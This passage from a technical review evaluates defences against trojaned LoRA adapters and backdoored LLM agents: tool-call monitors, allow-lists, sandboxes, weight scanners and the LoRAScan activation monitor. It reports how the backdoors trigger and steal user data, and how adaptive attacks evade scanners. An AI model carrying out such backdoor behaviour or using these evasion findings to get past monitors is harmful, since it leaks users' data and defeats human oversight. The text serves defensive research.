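Syros and colleagues trained the coding agents to acknowledge the trigger in their reasoning before acting. When they left these acknowledgements out of the training data, attack success in unfamiliar repositories fell to 1% or less. Someone who read the reasoning might have caught these trojans, though adapters like those of Chang and colleagues can alter that reasoning too.

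### Defences that don't inspect actions

Zhang and Pei tested filters that many assistants apply to search results. A reranker keeps only the most relevant results, and the programs NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard scan them for malicious instructions. In this attack, the attacker's server receives the stolen details and returns a result that steers the assistant to ask the user for more details.

| Content of the attacker's reply | Passed the reranker | Also passed NeMo Guardrails | Also passed LLM Guard |
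|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant information only | 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Open instructions to ask for details | 66.1% | 40.3% | 27.1% |
| Instructions disguised as information | 88.6% | 86.7% | 81.2% |

None of these filters could have prevented the first theft, because the details leave in the outgoing request and the filters examine only what comes back. The percentages measure how often the attacker could influence the rest of the conversation. Zhang and Pei used the success rates to estimate how much more a user would then disclose, but didn't test this with real users.

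Further training on clean examples didn't remove the trojans either. When Wang and colleagues tried it on the operating-system and shopping agents, attack success stayed at 90% or more. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to it.

Syros and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks left attack success almost unchanged, at 96.2% for the smaller model and 83.8% for the larger. They conclude that training which reinforces good behaviour is not an effective defence, but their evidence is narrower because they used only a short round of training designed to restore coding skill.

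Methods for detecting trojans in chat models may not carry over to agents, where the signs of a trojan can be faint, or appear several steps late and mixed with normal tool results. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) describes a preliminary test of one such method, which compares the probabilities that a suspect model and a reference model assign to each word.

### Checking each call before it runs

A malicious tool call has to reach the harness before it can do harm, so the harness can inspect it even if the trigger is unknown. Pallakonda and colleagues built a two-stage monitor. A small classifier rates each call as safe, suspicious or critical in about 4 milliseconds. If the rating is critical, a language model uses the conversation to assess whether the user's request justifies the call.

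They tested the monitor on 10,007 terminal calls, about a third of them malicious.

| Monitor | Malicious calls caught | Legitimate calls flagged | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With GPT-5 nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |

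The second stage matters because many legitimate commands, such as deleting a folder at the user's request, look dangerous out of context. But a weak judge can dismiss correct flags from the first-stage classifier, as the smallest judge did with two malicious calls.

A false-alarm rate of 1.73% would still interrupt a busy agent often. If errors are independent, an agent that makes 50 legitimate calls during a task has about a 58% chance of at least one false alarm. The average delay should be shorter in normal use than in the test, since only about one in six legitimate calls would go to the judge.

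The 100% detection rate is much weaker evidence than it seems. As Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge, all the malicious calls contained the same command, so the test shows that the monitor detects one theft repeated across thousands of conversations. The address in that command also contained an abbreviation of "exfiltration", which may have helped the judge. The calls came from the conversations used to train the trojaned models, not from live agents. None of them were in the classifier's own training data, which makes the result more convincing, but nobody has shown how well the monitor would detect a theft disguised as a web search.

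Zhang and Pei recommend checks that would be better suited to detecting their attack. A monitor could flag any outgoing request that contains long unreadable strings or is built from the user's stored details. They didn't test either check.

Pallakonda and colleagues also found a way to test a model before anyone uses it. They raised the temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random, and sent ordinary requests without the trigger. At the highest setting, the trojaned models made the malicious call 2–4% of the time, while the clean models never made it. A tester who sent 1,000 such requests to a trojaned model would expect to see the call at least 20 times. However, the researchers recognised the call because they had written it, and a real tester would need a monitor that can spot an unknown one.

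### Limiting what an agent can do

Other defences restrict the agent whether or not it has a trojan. An allow-list names the websites, commands or recipients an agent may use, and the harness blocks everything else. Zhang and Pei propose one for outgoing requests, which should stop an assistant from contacting an unknown server. The list offers less protection if it doesn't cover some kinds of network traffic or if it permits services where anyone can open an account. Nobody tested an allow-list against the trojaned agents described here.

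Least privilege means giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. An agent without access to the user's passwords can't upload them, even if every detector fails. Zhang and Pei suggest separating the tool that reads stored details from the one that sends web requests, so a single chain of calls can't do both without special permission.

*Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) comes closest to testing least privilege. It describes a LoRA-trained trojan in Qwen3-8B that leaks data through DNS lookups. The trojan never activated when the model had no tools, which supports removing tools an agent doesn't need. But most useful agents need at least one tool, and the test didn't measure how much harm a partly restricted agent could do.

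Restricting tools can also make a trojan harder to find. Syros and colleagues built one that needed both the trigger and a particular tool to activate. With the tool available, it worked 62.8% of the time on the smaller model and 95% on the larger. Without the tool, or in a different harness, it never worked. A tester who removes that tool as a precaution would miss the trojan, which could still activate for users who keep the tool. Tests therefore have to use the same harness and tools as the finished application, just as they have to use the same quantization settings.

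Isolation means running the agent in a sandbox, a separate environment with its own copy of the files. If a trojan deletes everything there, the originals survive. But a sandbox with internet access and real passwords would still allow theft. Syros and colleagues recommend sandboxes and used them to contain their own experiments, but they didn't measure how much damage a sandbox would prevent for a user.

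A harness can also ask the user to confirm any action that is hard to reverse, such as a payment, a deletion or an email. None of these studies tested confirmation with real people. It would probably work better for a few serious actions than for every call, since people who see constant requests tend to approve them automatically. The request should show the exact command, because the agent's description of a malicious call may leave out the harmful part. Confirmation would do little against the assistants that leaked stored details, because few people would think a web search needs their approval.

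## Scanning an adapter's weights for a trojan

A scanner that reads an adapter's weights could find a trojan before anyone loads the file, while checking an agent's actions can stop the trojan only once the adapter is in use. Three published scanners separated trojaned from clean adapters almost perfectly, but each team tested its scanner on adapters it had trained itself. Some of these scanners did little better than guessing when the trigger, base model or training method changed.

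Weight scanning is attractive because the defender doesn't have to know the trigger, write test prompts or run the base model. Lelle's scanner takes less than a second per adapter on an ordinary processor, so one machine could check 1,000 adapters in about a quarter of an hour. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues add that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, but this change in behaviour can't affect a scan of stored weights.

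### Size and concentration

The scanners look for unusual patterns in the update $\Delta W$. Its largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, is the largest factor by which it can stretch any input. The next, $\sigma_2$, is the largest factor for inputs at right angles to the one stretched most, and so on. An update of rank $r$ has at most $r$ nonzero singular values.

The Frobenius norm measures the overall size of an update, and there are two equivalent ways to calculate it:

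$$\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\Delta W_{ij}^2}=\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\dots}$$

Two small updates show the difference between size and concentration:

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix $P$ turns the input (1, 0) into (4, 0) and the input (0, 1) into (0, 3), so its singular values are 4 and 3. The matrix $Q$ turns (1, 0) into (3, 4), which has length 5, and (0, 1) into (0, 0), so its singular values are 5 and 0. Both matrices contain the same four numbers and have a Frobenius norm of 5, but $Q$ responds to only one input direction. A trojan that connects one trigger to one output might have weights like $Q$, and several researchers have looked for that pattern.

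### The largest singular value

Dong and colleagues expected trojaned adapters to have abnormal singular values, because training has to store a link between the trigger and the attacker's content. They compared their trojaned adapters with clean ones, including some from Hugging Face. For each adapter, they plotted the largest singular value of the query update against that of the value update, at shallow, middle and deep layers.

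The trojaned adapters formed a tight cluster, while most of the clean ones were spread widely. However, clean adapters trained with the same settings as the trojaned ones fell close to the cluster. The other clean adapters were spread out because their makers had used different algorithms, data and settings. The largest singular value mostly reflected those choices, and Dong and colleagues concluded that it could not reliably detect their trojans.

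Any test of a scanner needs the same control, a clean adapter trained the same way as the trojaned ones. Without it, a scanner can get a perfect score by detecting one laboratory's training recipe. Dong and colleagues examined only one number per matrix, so their result doesn't rule out scanners that use more information.

### A classifier trained on whole updates

In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to tell trojaned adapters from clean ones by their weights, instead of choosing a statistic to measure. They also released PADBench, a collection of 13,300 clean and trojaned adapters covering several base models, tasks, triggers and variants of LoRA.

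For an adapter that changes the query and value projections of Llama-2-7B, the scanner computes the product $BA$ for each of the 64 matrices and stacks the results into a 64 × 4,096 × 4,096 block of about 1.07 billion numbers. The block has the same shape whatever the adapter's rank. A convolutional layer condenses the block by applying small filters across it, and further layers classify the adapter as clean or trojaned. The researchers used 80% of the adapters in each experiment for training and 20% for testing.

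The classifier was 98.3–100% accurate for all 11 combinations of task data and trigger on Llama-2-7B, and its accuracy was in the same range on seven base models. An older detector, which analyses a model's responses to a set of queries, was 51% accurate on instruction-following adapters, about the same as guessing.

These tests used the same kind of trigger for training and testing. Sun and colleagues also trained classifiers on one kind of trigger and tested them on others, using adapters that sort news stories by topic. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in percent.

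| Trigger in the test adapters | Trained on fixed sentence | Trained on rare word | Trained on sentence structure | Trained on writing style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 98.3 | 50.0 | 61.3 | 50.0 |
| Rare word | 54.3 | 100 | 56.7 | 50.0 |
| Sentence structure | 54.3 | 50.0 | 99.3 | 50.0 |
| Writing style | 64.3 | 50.0 | 95.3 | 100 |

In 11 of the 12 tests on an unfamiliar kind of trigger, accuracy was below 65%, where guessing would give 50%. The results were better by AUC, the chance that a scanner scores a random trojaned adapter higher than a random clean one. AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so a different threshold would have caught more trojans. A hub could choose that threshold only if it had clean adapters similar to the ones it wanted to check.

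When Sun and colleagues trained on three kinds of trigger and combined several classifiers, accuracy on the fourth kind rose to 90–95%. Their claim that the scanner can detect unknown attacks depends on this version. All four kinds of trigger also came from the same laboratory and used the same task and base model, so an attack from elsewhere could be harder to detect.

A classifier trained on ordinary LoRA adapters was at least 99% accurate on three variants of LoRA but only 50% accurate on AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank during training. Its AUC on AdaLoRA was 0.000, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, so it ranked every clean adapter as more suspicious than every trojaned one. The difference it used to separate clean from trojaned adapters was evidently real, but reversed in AdaLoRA. A classifier trained on AdaLoRA adapters detected trojans in AdaLoRA adapters perfectly.

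The classifier was much more robust to changes in rank. After training on rank-256 adapters, it was at least 96% accurate at every rank tested from 8 to 2,048.

### Twenty numbers per adapter

The detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues uses 20 inputs instead of the billion: five statistics for each of the four attention projections in one late layer. The last two columns give the values for the small matrices $P$ and $Q$.

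| Statistic | What it measures | $P$ | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | The strongest stretch | 4 | 5 |
| Frobenius norm | Overall size | 5 | 5 |
| Energy concentration | The largest singular value's share of their sum | 57% | 100% |
| Spectral entropy | How evenly the singular values share that sum | 0.68 | 0 |
| Kurtosis | How far a few extreme entries dominate | 1.15 | 1.15 |

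The detector can calculate the first four without analysing the full matrix. It splits each thin matrix into a part with perpendicular columns of length one ($Q_B$ or $Q_A$) and a small square part ($R_B$ or $R_A$):

$$B=Q_BR_B,\quad A^\top=Q_AR_A \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta W=Q_B\,(R_BR_A^\top)\,Q_A^\top$$

$Q_B$ and $Q_A$ have orthonormal columns, so the non-zero singular values of $\Delta W$ are those of $R_BR_A^\top$, which is only 16 × 16 at rank 16.

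Logistic regression then turns the 20 numbers into one score. It rescales each number, multiplies it by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a value between 0 and 1. The detector flags an adapter whose score reaches a threshold.

The researchers built a separate detector for each of three base models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. They used 400 clean and 100 trojaned adapters to train each detector and set its threshold, then tested it on another 50 clean and 50 trojaned adapters. The three detectors classified all 300 test adapters correctly.

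This is a strong result on a narrow test. The researchers used different random seeds for the training and test adapters but the same two triggers and three levels of poisoning, so the "unseen" adapters were new files without new attacks. Even for adapters made in exactly this way, finding no false alarms among 150 clean adapters is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2%.

The paper also doesn't list the task data for the trojaned adapters, only for the clean ones, so a difference in the two groups' advertised skills, rather than the trojans, might explain the results. It doesn't report how often the triggers worked. According to the abstract, the test adapters covered code and classification, but the list of clean test adapters includes neither.

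One experiment suggests that the trojan itself leaves a trace in the weights. On Llama, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the strongest direction in the output projection's update and listed the 20 words it favoured most. With 5% poisoned data, the attacker's chosen word was around fifth on the list on average. With 1%, it was usually absent, as it was for clean adapters. This evidence applies to trojans that produce a fixed word, which jailbreak backdoors do not.

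The best single statistic differed between base models. Kurtosis had the highest average AUC on Llama (0.979), energy concentration on Qwen (0.832) and entropy on Gemma (0.823). The largest singular value, which Dong and colleagues had tried, did poorly on all three (0.62–0.65), and only the Frobenius norm did worse (0.57–0.61).

### Uneven changes across an adapter

Lelle's results were nearly the opposite, with size separating trojaned from clean adapters much better than concentration did. The two studies used different base models, and Lelle's adapters changed feed-forward matrices as well as attention. Even with these differences, a general signature of a trojan should not reverse between studies.

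Lelle's best statistic measures how unevenly an adapter's changes are spread. It first calculates the typical change per weight in each of the 196 matrices, where matrix $\ell$ has $d_\ell$ rows and $k_\ell$ columns:

$$s_\ell=\frac{\lVert B_\ell A_\ell\rVert_F}{\sqrt{d_\ell k_\ell}}$$

The statistic is the standard deviation of these 196 values. It was higher in trojaned adapters, probably because their feed-forward changes were 1.9–2.9% larger than in clean adapters, while their attention changes were only 0.4–1.4% larger.

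On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, all 30 trojaned adapters scored higher than all four clean ones, but the gap between the groups was only about 1%. Lelle also picked the statistic from 19 candidates using the same 34 adapters, which makes perfect separation more likely.

Lelle set the threshold at the highest score among four clean adapters, which are far too few to establish a false-alarm rate. A fifth clean adapter from the same process would have a one-in-five chance of scoring above the other four, so a threshold set this way should flag about 20% of new clean adapters on average. Lelle expects thresholds to rise as the clean sample grows.

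Changing the rank moved the statistic much more than the poison did. In this table, all values are in units of 0.00001.

| Rank | Clean adapters | Trojaned adapters |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.75–8.13 | 8.29–8.55 |
| 16 | 10.24–10.52 | 10.62–11.19 |
| 32 | 12.55–12.81 | 13.04–13.43 |

The threshold for rank 16 would miss every trojaned adapter at rank 8 and flag every clean one at rank 32. Lelle points out that a defender can read the rank from the configuration file and use a matching threshold. That solves the problem of differing ranks, but the file doesn't record other choices that could affect the size of the changes, such as the learning rate or training length.

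On Qwen 2.5 7B, even the random seed affected the original statistic more than the poison did. Its AUC fell from 1.000 to 0.645, and the best alternative statistic caught only 9 of 19 trojaned adapters without flagging a clean one. On Llama 3.2 1B, the original statistic was close to guessing (0.556), but four others perfectly separated three clean adapters from three trojaned ones. A meaningless statistic would do this by chance one time in ten, and Lelle tried many statistics. The perfect results at ranks 8 and 32 are more convincing because Lelle had already chosen the statistic, though they also come from only six adapters each.

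The scores also don't match how often the trojan works. An adapter trained with 10 poisoned examples scored 11.13, well above the threshold, although its trigger worked no more often than on a clean adapter. Adapters trained with 20 poisoned examples scored lower, averaging 10.85, although their triggers worked about 73% of the time. The statistic may reflect the altered training data rather than a working trojan.

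Knowing that someone tried to poison an adapter could still be useful. But each poisoned example also had a false label, so the scanner may be detecting labelling mistakes, which honest datasets contain too. Lelle could test this by training adapters with the same number of false labels and no trigger. If those adapters also scored above the threshold, the scanner would flag honest publishers whose data is mislabelled.

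### Adapters from other sources

| | Sun and colleagues | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Lelle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters | 13,300 in the whole collection | 600 per base model | 34 in the main test |
| Weights read | Attention, all layers | Attention, one layer | Attention and feed-forward, all layers |
| Accuracy on unfamiliar triggers | 50–95%, or 90–95% after broader training | Not tested | Not tested |
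| Change of base model | New classifier if matrix sizes differ | New detector | New threshold and sometimes a new statistic |
| Attacker who knows the scanner | Tested | Assumed absent | Not tested |

These studies give good evidence that poisoning leaves a measurable difference when nearly everything else stays the same. On a public hub, however, publishers choose their own data, rank, learning rate and training length, and variation in those choices could easily hide a difference of 1%. A more convincing test would measure the false alarm rate on adapters from hundreds of unrelated publishers and the detection rate on trojans from another laboratory.

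The results also don't cover adapters made by fusion, because all three teams trained their trojans directly on poisoned data. A scanner that reads only attention updates can't detect a trojan that is only in the feed-forward matrices, where Liu and colleagues put theirs in *LoRATK*. A hub would need a scanner that reads every matrix an adapter changes.

Merging two clean adapters could cause the opposite error. If their updates are orthogonal and have the same Frobenius norm, the norm of their sum is about 41% larger. Lelle measured differences of only a few percent between trojaned and clean adapters, so a scanner based on size might wrongly flag the merged adapter.

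### Attackers who know the scanner

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to their detector, and describe resistance to adaptive attacks as an open problem. The assumption may be reasonable for a new and little-used scanner, but less so for one that a major hub has announced. An attacker could run a public scanner on each adapter and upload only those that pass.

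Sun and colleagues tested whether attackers could fool the scanner by altering a finished adapter's weights. Random changes never worked, but changes guided by a copy of the scanner often did. They argue that these guided changes badly damage the adapter, which is true in some of their tests. In another, the altered adapters evaded the scanner 86.8% of the time and kept their task accuracy of 97%, and the trigger still worked 57% of the time on average.

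### False alarms on a large hub

Even a very accurate scanner would mostly flag clean adapters if trojans are rare. Suppose a hub has 100,000 adapters, 100 of them with a trojan, and a scanner detects 99% of the trojans and wrongly flags 1% of the clean adapters. It would flag 99 adapters with trojans and 999 clean ones. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many trojans a real hub contains.

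| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaned | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Clean | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 flagged adapters (9%) have a trojan. For about half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.1%. Showing that a scanner is that reliable would require testing it on about 3,000 clean adapters without a false alarm. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested 150 clean adapters across three detectors.

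A hub that removed every flagged adapter would wrongly accuse 999 publishers. It would do better to use the scanner to choose which adapters to test further. If a behavioural test takes five minutes per adapter, 100 processors could test the flagged adapters in 55 minutes, while testing all 100,000 would take about three and a half days.

The decision is easier for a user, who can choose another adapter. If the scanner had these error rates, an adapter that passed would have about a 1 in 99,000 chance of containing a trojan, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the scan.

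## Testing behaviour and watching activations

A behavioural test finds a trojan only if one of the test prompts is close enough to the trigger to activate the trojan. A monitor that runs while the adapter is in use doesn't require anyone to guess the trigger, because it checks prompts as they arrive. In its developers' tests, the best-performing monitor designed for LoRA adapters rejected 98.5% of prompts containing the trigger and 3.4% of ordinary ones.

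### Searching for an unknown trigger

Khilar (2026) explains in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that a small language model has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and that a trigger can be several tokens long. There are about 125 trillion possible three-token triggers, so testing random phrases is hopeless if only the exact phrase works.

Fortunately for testers, many trojans also respond to similar phrases. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted triggers also drew harmful responses from backdoored models. A test's chance of success therefore depends on how many of its prompts fall in the trigger's neighbourhood, meaning the set of inputs that activate the trojan. If a share $c$ of the possible test prompts falls there and the tester draws $n$ of them at random, the chance of at least one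 hit is:

$$P(\text{hit}) = 1-(1-c)^n$$

This is what 600 prompts would achieve:

| Share of prompts in the neighbourhood | Expected hits in 600 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.6 | 45% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.06 | 6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.6% |

Adding more prompts raises the chance of a hit only slowly. For a 95% chance, the tester would need about 3,000 prompts in the second row and 300,000 in the last. Choosing prompts nearer the trigger helps much more, but the tester doesn't know which prompts those are. If 600 prompts produce no hits, the true rate could still be as high as 0.5% on prompts of the same kind, and the tester learns nothing about other kinds.

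Some methods try to recover the trigger from the model itself. A model may have memorised its poisoned training examples, so a tester can let it write freely and look for traces of them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a model whose trojan responded to obsessive talk about a fictional series. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. Methods that search more actively have had mixed results. According to Khilar, searches in one contest recovered triggers about as well as random sentences did, while a later scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models without a false alarm.

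Khilar's own method uses the weights to find a word to test. On two small models, the word it ranked first out of the whole vocabulary was part of the trigger in all 14 cases. The models were fully fine-tuned rather than adapted with LoRA, and an attacker who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the trojan.

### Test prompts written by language models

Dong and colleagues tested a defender who knows roughly what kind of request might contain the trigger. Their trojans inserted a link to a fake website when the user asked for references. The defender knew to try requests for information, but not that asking for references was the trigger. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and Yi-34B-chat each wrote 150 requests for information.

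The table compares the results with the highest false activation rate that any adapter of the same kind had shown on ordinary questions.

| Model size | Trojan | Hits in 600 prompts | Hit rate | Highest false activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Plain poisoning | 1 | 0.17% | 0.19% |
| 7B | POLISHED | 4 | 0.67% | 0.19% |
| 7B | FUSION with Vicuna | 4 | 0.67% | 0.19% |
| 33B | Plain poisoning | 0 | 0% | 0.19% |
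| 33B | POLISHED | 6 | 1.0% | 0.97% |
| 33B | FUSION with Vicuna | 22 | 3.67% | 0.19% |

Dong and colleagues consider all but the last result close to the false activation rates. This slightly understates two of the 7B results, which are more than three times the highest rate on ordinary questions, but a tester could still easily miss four hits in 600.

Yi-34B-chat wrote all 22 prompts that activated the last adapter, about 15% of the 150 it wrote in total. Many of them asked for detailed information or evidence, which is close in meaning to asking for references. None of the 450 prompts from the other three models activated the adapter, so a tester who used only GPT-4 would have judged it safe.

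The researchers also knew which link to search for, which a real tester would not. Someone reading 600 answers would have to notice an unfamiliar web address and then decide whether it was malicious or one of the false links that language models sometimes invent. Dong and colleagues suggest, but did not test, starting from prompts that get a suspicious answer and refining them until the tester recovers the trigger.

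### Lelle's probe battery

Lelle tested a smaller set of phrases much more systematically on the adapters that label messages as harmless or as prompt injections. The full set has 21 phrases: the trigger, five other references to RFC documents, five references to other technical authorities, five strings of rare words and five claims of authority. The tester puts each phrase in front of known injections and records how often the adapter labels them harmless.

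Two numbers summarise the results. The mean rate is the average over all the phrases, and the outlier gap is the highest rate for any phrase minus that mean. A trojan that responds to very few phrases raises the gap most clearly, and one that responds to many also raises the mean.

Lelle tested an adapter trained with 25 poisoned examples, using every phrase except the exact trigger. The most effective phrase got about 98% of injections labelled harmless, 72 percentage points above the average of 26.5%. With a clean adapter, the most effective phrase was 1.5 points above the average.

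The thresholds are the highest values among four clean adapters. With the exact trigger left out, they are 2.5 points for the gap and 0.8% for the mean. Lelle then tested 30 adapters trained with 15 to 24 poisoned examples:

| Phrases in the test | Number | Caught by gap | Caught by mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 21 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| All except the exact trigger | 20 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
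| No RFC references | 15 | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

The middle row matters most because it shows that a tester doesn't need the exact trigger. Any RFC reference was close enough. Without an RFC reference, the test missed only some of the weaker trojans. On this base model, Lelle's weight statistic caught every adapter that the test missed.

As with the weight statistic, four clean adapters are too few to establish a false alarm rate. A gap of 2.5 points amounts to fewer than two of the 60 test injections, so one or two labelling mistakes could push a clean adapter over the limit. This seems to have happened in Lelle's later experiment with a second trigger, where a clean adapter had a gap of 3.1 points. Lelle doesn't mention that the paper's own threshold would flag this adapter. The mean was more reliable here, at 0.3%.

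The same thresholds also worked on other base models, though the samples were small. They correctly separated six trojaned adapters from one clean adapter on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and three trojaned adapters from one clean adapter on Llama 3.2 1B. The test worked on Llama even without RFC references, because the trojan responded to the trigger's first word, which several of the remaining phrases shared.

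The test nearly failed on the second trigger once Lelle removed every phrase that resembled it. The three trojaned adapters had gaps of 1.9, 2.5 and 3.1 points, compared with 2.9 for the clean one. The mean clearly exceeded its threshold for two of the three. The trigger still worked 67–90% of the time on these adapters, so they would have been dangerous in use, but a test with a reasonable-looking list of phrases would have found almost nothing.

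The method also needs a simple definition of a bad answer. For an injection filter, that is any injection it labels harmless. A tester checking a role-play or medical adapter would have to recognise an unknown hidden behaviour in free text, which is harder than the problem Lelle tested.

### How LoRAScan detects a trigger

*LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that looks for the trigger's effect inside the adapter. Using it doesn't require knowing the trigger or what it sets off.

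LoRAScan monitors the $r$ numbers that the adapter's down-projection matrix $A$ produces for each token and checks them for spikes. If a row of $A$ points in the direction that the trigger adds to the input, the output of $A$ will be unusually large at the trigger's tokens and ordinary elsewhere.

Obidov and colleagues call each adapted matrix in each layer an insertion site. For one prompt at one site, let $M$ be the size of $A$'s output at the token where it is largest, and $\bar a$ the average size over all the tokens. The spike score is:

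$$s = M\,\log\!\left(1+\frac{M}{\bar a}\right)$$

The score is highest when the output is both large and concentrated on a few tokens, as these invented values show:

| Prompt | Largest output ($M$) | Average output ($\bar a$) | Spike score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.37 |
| Stronger at every token | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.52 |
| Stronger at the trigger only | 2.2 | 1.05 | 2.49 |

A triggered prompt's score of 2.49 is easy to spot only if ordinary prompts have similar scores. If ordinary prompts average 1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the triggered prompt is about 11 standard deviations above average. With a standard deviation of 0.8, it is only 1.4 standard deviations above average, which could be chance.

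LoRAScan therefore monitors only the 5% of sites where spike scores vary least. For an adapter with 196 adapted matrices, that would be about ten sites. To find them, the operator runs 40 ordinary prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, before the adapter goes into use and calculates the spike scores at every site.

The software then converts each chosen site's score into standard deviations above its usual average and takes the mean across these sites. This gives one overall score $S$ per prompt. The limit comes from the overall scores of the same 40 prompts:

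$$\tau = \text{median}(S) + 4.45\times\text{MAD}(S)$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a score from the median. If the median is −0.1 and the MAD is 0.3, the limit is 1.235. LoRAScan rejects any prompt that scores above the limit before the model writes anything. Other prompts go through the adapted model as usual, and the adapter's weights never change.

### How well LoRAScan worked

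Obidov and colleagues tested 75 adapters built with the BackdoorLLM benchmark, one for each combination of five chat models, five attacks and three hidden behaviours. The behaviours were answering harmful requests, adding negative phrases and refusing to help. The models were versions of DeepSeek, Llama-2, Llama-3, OpenChat and Vicuna with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Depending on the attack, the trigger was a single word, a phrase, several parts that had to appear in order, or any one of several alternatives.

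The typical triggered prompt had a spike score 1.78 times that of a clean prompt, and the median ratio was above 1 for every adapter. The next table compares LoRAScan with three other detectors that reject prompts, using averages over the five models.

| Detector | Jailbreak caught | Negative sentiment caught | Refusal caught | Ordinary prompts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRAScan | 97.4% | 98.1% | 99.5% | 3.4% |
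| ONION | 67.1% | 73.1% | 73.6% | 5.6% |
| BEAT | 33.8% | 19.1% | 0.1% | 6.6% |
| ConfGuard | 24.3% | 4.2% | 100% | 39.3% |

ONION flags words that make the text read oddly, and ConfGuard flags unusually confident output. BEAT, the refusal probe, was designed only for jailbreak backdoors, so its last two detection rates are unsurprising. Its jailbreak result is far below the near-perfect detection its developers reported. One possible reason is a stricter threshold for rejecting prompts, since BEAT rejected only about 0.6% of ordinary prompts in the jailbreak tests here.

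Monitoring the output of $A$ at the chosen sites caught 98.5% of triggered prompts, compared with 81.2% for all sites and 54.9% for a random 5% of sites. Monitoring the output of $B$ instead of $A$ at the chosen sites lowered detection to 92.3%.

Obidov and colleagues also compared LoRAScan with defences that change the model or the way it writes. These are some of the results for DeepSeek, as the percentage of prompts that produced the hidden behaviour:

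| Defence | Jailbreak, with trigger | Jailbreak, no trigger | Negative sentiment, with trigger | Negative sentiment, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.86 | 24.65 | 100 | 1.3 |
| LoRAScan | 0 | 24.65 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| Further training on clean data | 10.10 | 8.48 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

The columns without a trigger show how often the hidden behaviour appears anyway, not the false alarm rate. The 24.65% means that this model answered about a quarter of the harmful requests that had no trigger. LoRAScan didn't change that rate, because those requests don't cause a spike. The false alarm rate in this jailbreak test was 0.8%.

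Further training was the next most effective defence overall, but it sometimes removed the trigger's effect by making the model unsafe even without the trigger. On Llama-3, the share of harmful requests answered without a trigger rose from 2.6% to 51.9%, the same as with a trigger.

LoRAScan's limit would reject about 0.1% of ordinary prompts if scores followed a normal distribution, but the actual rate was over 30 times higher. Forty prompts is a small sample for estimating such a rare event, and the software uses the same 40 to choose the sites and set the limit. The Alpaca prompts may also differ from the test prompts. This mismatch could be a bigger problem for an adapter that writes legal documents or answers medical questions in Chinese, because its normal inputs are very different from general instructions. The results don't include a separate test of such adapters.

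All the triggers were words or phrases, which suits a method that looks for a spike at a few tokens. A trigger spread over a whole prompt, such as a topic or writing style, might produce a weaker spike. Obidov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could train adapters to avoid spikes, but they didn't test LoRAScan against such adapters.

Other research gives mixed evidence about how well activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt, reveal triggers. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly using internal features. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that triggers planted in pre-training reuse parts of the model that already handle language, and warns that this may defeat detectors that look for abnormal activity. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found a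 trigger signal travelling where a search for language-like activity would miss it. These warnings concern whole models. LoRAScan avoids part of the problem by reading only the adapter's output, where the base model's activity can't hide the signal.

### Testing once or monitoring every prompt

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues consider tests that run the model impractical for screening thousands of adapters with unknown triggers. Testing one adapter takes a modest amount of computation. Lelle's 20 phrases and 60 injections require 1,200 one-word answers, and Dong and colleagues needed 600 longer ones. The tester repeats the tests only if the application changes its quantization or combination of adapters, and the tests cause no delay for users.

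LoRAScan takes about 12 seconds to set up and then adds 30 milliseconds to every prompt, or about five minutes of computing a day for 10,000 daily prompts. The adapter must stay separate from the base model, because LoRAScan reads the output of $A$, and merging removes that output. A company that hosts the model can keep the adapter separate, but a customer who only sends prompts to the model can't.

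False alarms are a bigger problem for a monitor than for an adapter test, because each one blocks someone's legitimate request. A user can replace an adapter that a test wrongly flags. At LoRAScan's average false-alarm rate, a monitor would block about 340 of every 10,000 ordinary prompts.

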